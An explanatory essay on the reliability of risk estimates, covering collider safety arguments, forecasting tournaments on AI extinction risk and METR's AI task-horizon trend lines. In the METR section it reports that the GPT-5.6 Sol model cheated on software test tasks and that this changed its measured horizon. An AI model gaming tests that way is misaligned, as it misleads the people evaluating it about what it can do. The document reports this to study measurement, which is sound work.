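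Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the probability of failure on each demand is below y, and says nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this, the failure probability is y if the claim is right, and the system always fails if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

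y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with a risk of 1 if the argument is flawed, because the expert hasn't said how high the risk is if the claim is wrong.

To claim 1 in 1,000 on the strength of a believed bound of 1 in 10,000, x must satisfy

x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001,

so x is about 0.0009. The expert must be 99.91 per cent confident in the stronger claim. Someone who is 99 per cent confident can claim no better than 1 in 100, however small y is, because the remaining doubt sets a floor. In the Sizewell discussions, it was never clear how confident the assessors were or needed to be. Process standards don't fill this gap, since IEC 61508 gives no guidance on how confident anyone can be that a system meets its target.

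The worst case is very pessimistic, because few programs that miss their target fail every time. A short test can rule out the most extreme possibilities. If an expert is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, the formula supports a claim of only about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the claim can improve to about 1 in 1,700. Those 50 demands would be far too few to establish that figure on their own, and they help only if they resemble real use. Even unlimited testing would not support a claim better than 1 in 2,000 unless the expert said more about the initial belief, for example by giving some chance that the program has no faults.

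### Arguments that can fail together

A second argument can lower the floor on a risk estimate if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Suppose we add a second, independent argument to Ord and colleagues' example, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million, and the total risk falls from one in a million to about one in 500 million. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that no new paper could make a difference. But if a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, just as one event can disable two backup pumps in the same room, the total risk is about one in 10 million.

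Giddings and Mangano offered three arguments about black holes:

1. Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly.
2. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made similar black holes, and the charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth long ago.
3. If they were stable and had no charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

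The first two arguments rely on current ideas about how tiny black holes behave, so one mistake could undermine both. The third is more independent because it uses observations of stars, but it still needs a model of how black holes grow. The same two people developed all three arguments, so they could have carried a mistaken assumption from one to another.

Outside review helps for the same reason, if the reviewers are independent. Britain's nuclear safety principles require a team independent of the suppliers to check a safety system's finished software. They also require an independent assessment of the test programme. Ord and colleagues recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that a danger exists while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude,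 but they offer no measurements to support this.

Several reviews can all miss the same error. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart during a test because of a design error. The director of the laboratory that built it said that the engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", and that four reviews had missed it too. If each review had an independent 1 in 10 chance of overlooking the error, all four would do so only once in 10,000 times. More likely, the reviewers shared an assumption or the error was hard for any of them to see. Reviewers may add little if they have the same training, data or employer as the designers, or if they already know what the other reviewers concluded.

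### Does this make everything alarming?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The collider's critics, by contrast, had described a mechanism and given reasons to think it possible. The size of the harm also matters, because an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention in a way that the same chance of a house fire doesn't.

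Some rules would forbid almost everything. In 1946 an American appeals court, in a case about coal mining that might make a railway subside, declared that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's argument that nobody should take an avoidable risk of destroying all present and future goodness, however good the results could be. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the remaining risk without requiring either rule. People still have to decide how much risk to accept and what they would lose by giving up the experiment.

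People can reasonably demand more certainty when more is at stake. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, but would still object if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. He also thinks people cannot live with every doubt open at once, so they must treat most of their beliefs as certain until they have a reason to reconsider them. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, argues that people who cite unknown dangers as a reason to close colliders do science a disservice. The complaint is fair if they cannot say what might go wrong, but weaker against someone who has found a doubtful step in the safety argument.

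Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be wrong. If there were a 90 per cent chance that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion as it stands, and a 10 per cent chance that one in a million was right, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a sacrifice by describing a disaster so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply works only if those probabilities are well supported. Doubt about the argument behind an estimate can lower the estimate as well as raise it. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10 per cent and has a one-in-five chance of being flawed. If the risk would be 1 per cent when the argument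 is flawed, the overall estimate falls to about 8 per cent. If it would be 30 per cent, the estimate rises to 14 per cent.

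## Can forecasters' records support long-run estimates of AI risk?

Some people who work on AI think there is a significant chance that it will destroy humanity. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) quotes both in *The problem with P(doom)* and asks what a sensible estimate would look like.

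The psychologist Philip Tetlock judges forecasters in other fields by their records. He asks them about precisely defined events with deadlines, then waits to see who was right. The best are called superforecasters. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because no one would be left if it came true. But if the people who predict the next few years well also agreed about the long run, their record might be a reason to trust their long-run forecasts.

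### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director and Tetlock chief scientist, ran a tournament meant to get round these problems. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields and others were superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce predictions that both groups accepted.

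Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered these questions. The table gives each group's median, or middle answer.

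| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts also disagreed with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Only a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or more.

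Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. The researchers think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they ran little risk of being proved wrong about the distant future. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants gave more mundane reasons, such as other people's notes being hard to follow. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

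Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' figure was still six times as high. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so some of the difference may come from general views about how fragile the world is.

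The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

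### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three language model tests and in a mathematics competition for school students.

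| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also made larger errors on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed higher than either group expected. They had predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on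 climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical participant was no more accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably.

The institute found no significant link between accuracy on these questions and any view of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. So the short-run record gives an outsider no reason to prefer 3 per cent to 0.38 per cent, or vice versa.

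The four AI results favour the experts, but they are weaker evidence than four separate successes because they all resulted from one wave of progress in language models. The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which gives anyone who relied on their low estimate of AI risk some reason to raise it. But their answers to the AGI question suggest that faster progress alone would not have raised their risk estimate to the experts' figure.

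### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader replied that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models together had already solved three, so the jump to five was smaller than it looked.

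The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The median forecast was a task that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in the same survey saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's errors in forecasting AI test scores are a reason to suspect that these dates are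 too late, but they are only a rough guide to how late, because test scores can rise much faster than AI takes over whole jobs.

Panellists respond to evidence when they get it. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

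Researchers can also ask forecasters about smaller harms, which can be counted later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the next survey covered losses from cybercrime and smaller AI accidents as well as a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Harford describes another project involving Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to 10 per cent of the world's population. The systems estimated the chance that AI kills about a billion people at below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050.

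Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. It works less well if the large disaster has a different cause from the small ones. Counting frauds committed with AI may not help much in judging whether people could lose control of a much more capable system.

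### Predicting other people's answers

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay its forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts. The method assumes that participants can best predict the others' forecasts by working hard on the question itself, since the others are doing the same. In a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

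In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3 per cent among all the AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, this supports the lower estimates.

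Hadshar gives reasons for caution. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what their colleagues would say. The top fifth of AI experts also consisted of only five people.

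A participant who believes the risk is 20 per cent can get an excellent score by correctly predicting that superforecasters will say 0.4 per cent. The score measures her knowledge of the group, and the group could be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians will make later tournaments easier to game, because participants can start from the old figure and adjust it slightly. The estimates might then converge even if no one has learned more about AI.

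### Who answers, and what they are asked

The people who give these estimates are not a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts and 9 per cent of its superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that similar selection inflates most estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

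Selection can also make estimates too low. People who think AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it, and the careers of those who stay depend on thinking it is worth building. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside, arguing that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for governments, but we can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high.

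The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In the institute's survey of the public, the estimated risk of extinction was about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold shift in the experts' answers would be at least as large as the gap between their median and the superforecasters'.

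Forecasters' answers can also be mistaken for probabilities. In a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader noted that the institute had asked its panel what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress in 2030. A panellist who expects 30 per cent to choose the slow scenario answers "30" whether they are 51 or 99 per cent sure of that figure. The institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, and it agreed to correct a related mistake in how it had described them.

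Surveys often differ in what they count as a disaster. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey that asked researchers about the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, with a quarter of answers at 1 per cent or below and a quarter at 25 per cent or above. These estimates include futures in which people survive but lose control.

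A study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined catastrophe much more loosely than the tournament did. It counted a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's AI experts had given only 0.35 per cent for the same year, but the two figures may be compatible because the definitions differ so much.

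### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Their first argument is that there is no reference class of similar past events on which to base an estimate. Forecasters of political events can find loosely similar cases. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that no reference class is perfect and that the difference from political forecasting is one of degree.

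A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin the world's crops. The risk from AI depends on inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

That leaves subjective probability. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the huge spread of forecasts in the tournament. They read the participants' reasons and found speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), where she says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

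Estimates can differ widely even when some of them are well founded. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed widely about the Space Shuttle's risk of failure, but an outsider could use the record of rocket failures to tell whose figure was better. The spread in AI risk estimates is more troubling because no such record exists for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can find out which forecasters are good at estimating such small risks, because overestimating them hardly harms a forecaster's track record. Their last premise is that a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and "a forecaster with a good record said 10 per cent" is not such a reason. They consider this especially important for costly rules that burden some people more than others, such as limits on publishing AI models for anyone to use.

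They support forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, because people can check them, and they don't object to forecasting in general. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they mentioned that Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and values its work.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

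Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about track records with an example that can be checked. In it, two forecasters, Fay and Gus, know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fay always states the true probability, but Gus never answers below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that Fay would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring Gus, and conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

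They use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 90 per cent scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, if the event happens and ln 0.1, or −2.30, if it doesn't. Fay and Gus give different answers on only one question in 100, so Fay's average advantage over Gus across all questions is only about 0.000025.

The figure of a hundred million assumes that Fay and Gus answer different questions. One of them may get more predictable events than the other, and the effect of this luck is much larger than Fay's advantage. In a tournament they would answer the same questions, so their scores would be identical on 99 questions in 100 and the luck would cancel out.

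Suppose that they answer the same questions, and call Gus's minimum m, which is 0.01. On a question whose true probability p is below m, Fay's score minus Gus's is

ln(p/m) if the event happens, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)) if it doesn't.

Averaged over all values of p between 0 and m, this difference has a mean of about m/4 and a variance of about m/4. For a 95 per cent chance that Fay is ahead after N such questions, her expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

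N ≈ 1.645² × (m/4)/(m/4)² ≈ 10.8/m ≈ 1,100.

If only one question in 100 has a true probability below 1 per cent, they must answer about 110,000 questions in all. The table also gives results for the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

| What Fay and Gus answer | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
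|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume | About 100 million | About a trillion |
| The same questions, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1 per cent | About 1,100 | About 800 |

These figures are approximate, since only five or six of the 1,100 unlikely events would happen. But they show that a suitable test could expose Gus. The organisers could choose the questions without knowing the true probabilities, by picking those on which Fay answers below 1 per cent.

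A thousand rare events is still a lot for human forecasters, who had only 172 questions of all kinds in the 2022 tournament. Forecasting that many is more practical for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The events must also be largely independent, because a thousand questions about one stock-market crash would test a forecaster little more than a single question would.

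Testing forecasts of smaller probabilities takes more questions. If Gus's minimum were 1 in 10,000, it would take about 110,000 questions with true probabilities below that level to detect the exaggeration. A record could therefore show that someone exaggerates risks of 1 in 1,000, but it could hardly show the same for risks of one in a million.

More importantly, even a forecaster who passed the test would have shown skill only on the kinds of rare event it covered. Someone who judges the chance of bankruptcies and volcanic eruptions well may have no skill at judging AI risk. Cooke's method of weighting experts has the same weakness when the scoring questions don't resemble the real one. The claim that exaggeration is undetectable is too strong, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on it. Their argument rests mainly on the lack of a reference class, which makes it doubtful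 that any forecasting record would carry over to AI.

An unsure forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean of her range. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but they also argue that the score encourages exaggeration. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of her range. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100. This looks inflated beside the value she thinks most likely, but it is the correct overall probability, by the same reasoning that Ord and colleagues applied to particle colliders.

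### Can governments do without a number?

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision about AI risk implies a probability even if no one states one. Suppose a rule would cost as much as other programmes that save 10,000 lives, and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that kills ten million people. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

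Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may reject the rule for lack of a public justification, without taking a view on the risk. That position is coherent, but it assumes that leaving AI alone needs no defence. People exposed to the danger could ask for a justification of that choice too. Véliz, who is sceptical of the forecasts, also says that the people who bear most of the risk do not make the decisions.

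A reader of the 2024 essay objected that uncertainty is also a problem for the case against restricting AI development. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions are "likely to increase" it. They also write that anyone who trusts any of the estimates should trust the superforecasters', because domain experts have generally forecast worse. The tournament's later results weaken this advice, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts came closer on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would help if the risk is high.

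Defenders of numerical forecasts also say that numbers make forecasters accountable. Harford notes that many experts avoid being proved wrong by staying vague. We can see how badly superforecasters misjudged the chance of a gold medal in mathematics because they put it at 2.3 per cent instead of calling it "unlikely". This is a strong argument for stating probabilities of events that will soon be settled. It is much weaker for extinction by 2100, where probabilities can still show how far two people disagree but cannot be checked in time to be useful.

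A number can fail even as a way of communicating. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times the figure they would call optimistic. Without the number, though, nobody would have noticed how differently she and they understood optimism.

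A single probability also doesn't show what the forecaster expects governments to do. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, people would probably try to divert it, and a forecaster who expected them to succeed would give a low chance of disaster. Cancelling the mission because of that forecast would be a mistake. Some low estimates of AI risk may likewise assume that governments will regulate AI, so they are not evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

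To choose a policy, officials need to know how the risk would differ with and without it. Forecasters' records are even less useful for questions of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. The answers are also harder to check, because only one of the two options is ever tried.

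## What supports the numbers from AI trend lines and risk models?

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend, or calculate a risk from its parts, instead of asking forecasters for a probability. Both methods still depend on judgment, even though they follow written procedures and their results can look independent of anyone's opinion. People choose the tests, the period and the inputs, and equally reasonable choices can give very different answers.

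The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its chart shows the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors pore over the chart, and it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that it is holding up the global stock market.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software and research, which take a skilled person anything from a second to more than 20 hours. METR times people on some of the tasks and estimates the human time for the rest. An AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

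1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so its 80 per cent horizon is only about 70 minutes.

One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that a horizon is not the time an AI model can work unaided, or the length of job people can safely hand over. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

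The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the chart does not address reliability. METR's author accepts that some jobs need a success rate above 98 per cent, but measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. The zero-failure calculation used for software also gives about 300.

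### One AI model, several horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results, links to the code and raw data. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation, which gives the horizons some rule-based credibility, but they cannot repeat most of the tests because about 85 per cent of the tasks are private.

In early 2026 METR found a mistake in the calculation. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which inflated the horizons of the strongest AI models. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the error and gives results under other defensible modelling choices. The table shows how some of these choices affect the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6.

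| Choice | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Do both | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Pretend it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |

The last row is odd. An AI model that never failed a short task would be better than the real Opus 4.6, yet its horizon is three hours shorter. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

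Leaving out the public tasks makes such a difference because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The human completion times are also rough. Estimates by METR's researchers fall within a factor of four of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

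All the values in the table fall inside METR's own confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR discloses this imprecision, but someone who sees only a dot at 12 hours misses it, just as officials received a missile's accuracy figure without the doubts of the people who produced it.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most important choice was how to treat attempts in which it had cheated. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

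- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gives about 11 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40.
- Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these results robust. The standard rule makes sense for measuring how often the AI model does what people ask. Discarding attempts in which it cheated is reasonable for estimating what it could do without cheating, but this left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The tests were also nearly too easy. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

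### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR's author considers the growth rate more important than any single horizon, but the growth rate also depends on choices, such as which period to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a different doubling time for each period. The table's last column extends each trend from the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 167 hours, about a month of human work.

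| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The longest period has the most data but is a poor guide if progress really sped up in 2024. The shortest period would capture that change, but it relies on fewer AI models, and the newest of them have the least certain horizons. Lee writes that we don't know whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

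The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's previous set of 170 tasks and 131 days on its new set. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the line became steeper even though these AI models had not changed.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The METR author concedes that top engineers would have been faster, but many such errors do not affect the trend. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. This defence fails if the errors are larger for long tasks. The METR author also cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who warns that METR could be misjudging how much progress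 accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

Another critic points out in *How to game the METR plot* that the AI models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's authors explained that they had made as few tasks as they could while keeping the error bars acceptable. These tasks were enough to show that horizons had grown from seconds to hours, but they are much weaker evidence about a change of pace within a single year.

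### From a trend to a date

Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when very capable AI will arrive, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress, and has since updated its forecasts.

To turn horizons into a date for the first "automated coder", the project has to assume how the doubling time will change. There is a good argument that it will shrink, because an AI system that could do any human job would have no upper limit on its horizon, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. But this argument doesn't establish how fast the doubling time will shrink. METR's author says that this one parameter can move the project's date anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for setting it. *METR's data can't distinguish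 between trajectories* makes a similar point in its title.

A forecast can therefore change because of new measurements or a new assumption, and a new assumption can change it much more. The table illustrates this with my own simple extrapolation, not the project's model, to a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a working year. The extrapolation starts from Opus 4.5 and uses a doubling time of 131 days.

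| What changes | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every doubling takes 131 days | December 2028 |
| The starting horizon is 20 per cent lower | January 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before | January 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10 per cent more time than the one before | May 2030 |

A correction as large as METR's moves the forecast date by six weeks, while a modest change in the assumed shape of the trend curve moves it by about a year or more. Switching between METR's old and new sets of tasks, which give doubling times of 165 and 131 days, moves it by about ten months. That shift would look like a change in AI progress even though it came from a change in the test.

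New evidence in November 2026 led people to opposite conclusions about the pace of AI progress. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its AI models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast. But Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI to argue that such forecasts predict much faster progress than is actually occurring. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027*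 or METR's trend implied.

Both findings could be right, because they measure different things. METR's estimate relies on tests with easily checked answers, which METR says may exaggerate the improvement. Naam's data come from real work, which is closer to what the forecasts are about. But if people give better AI models harder work, the data could understate the progress.

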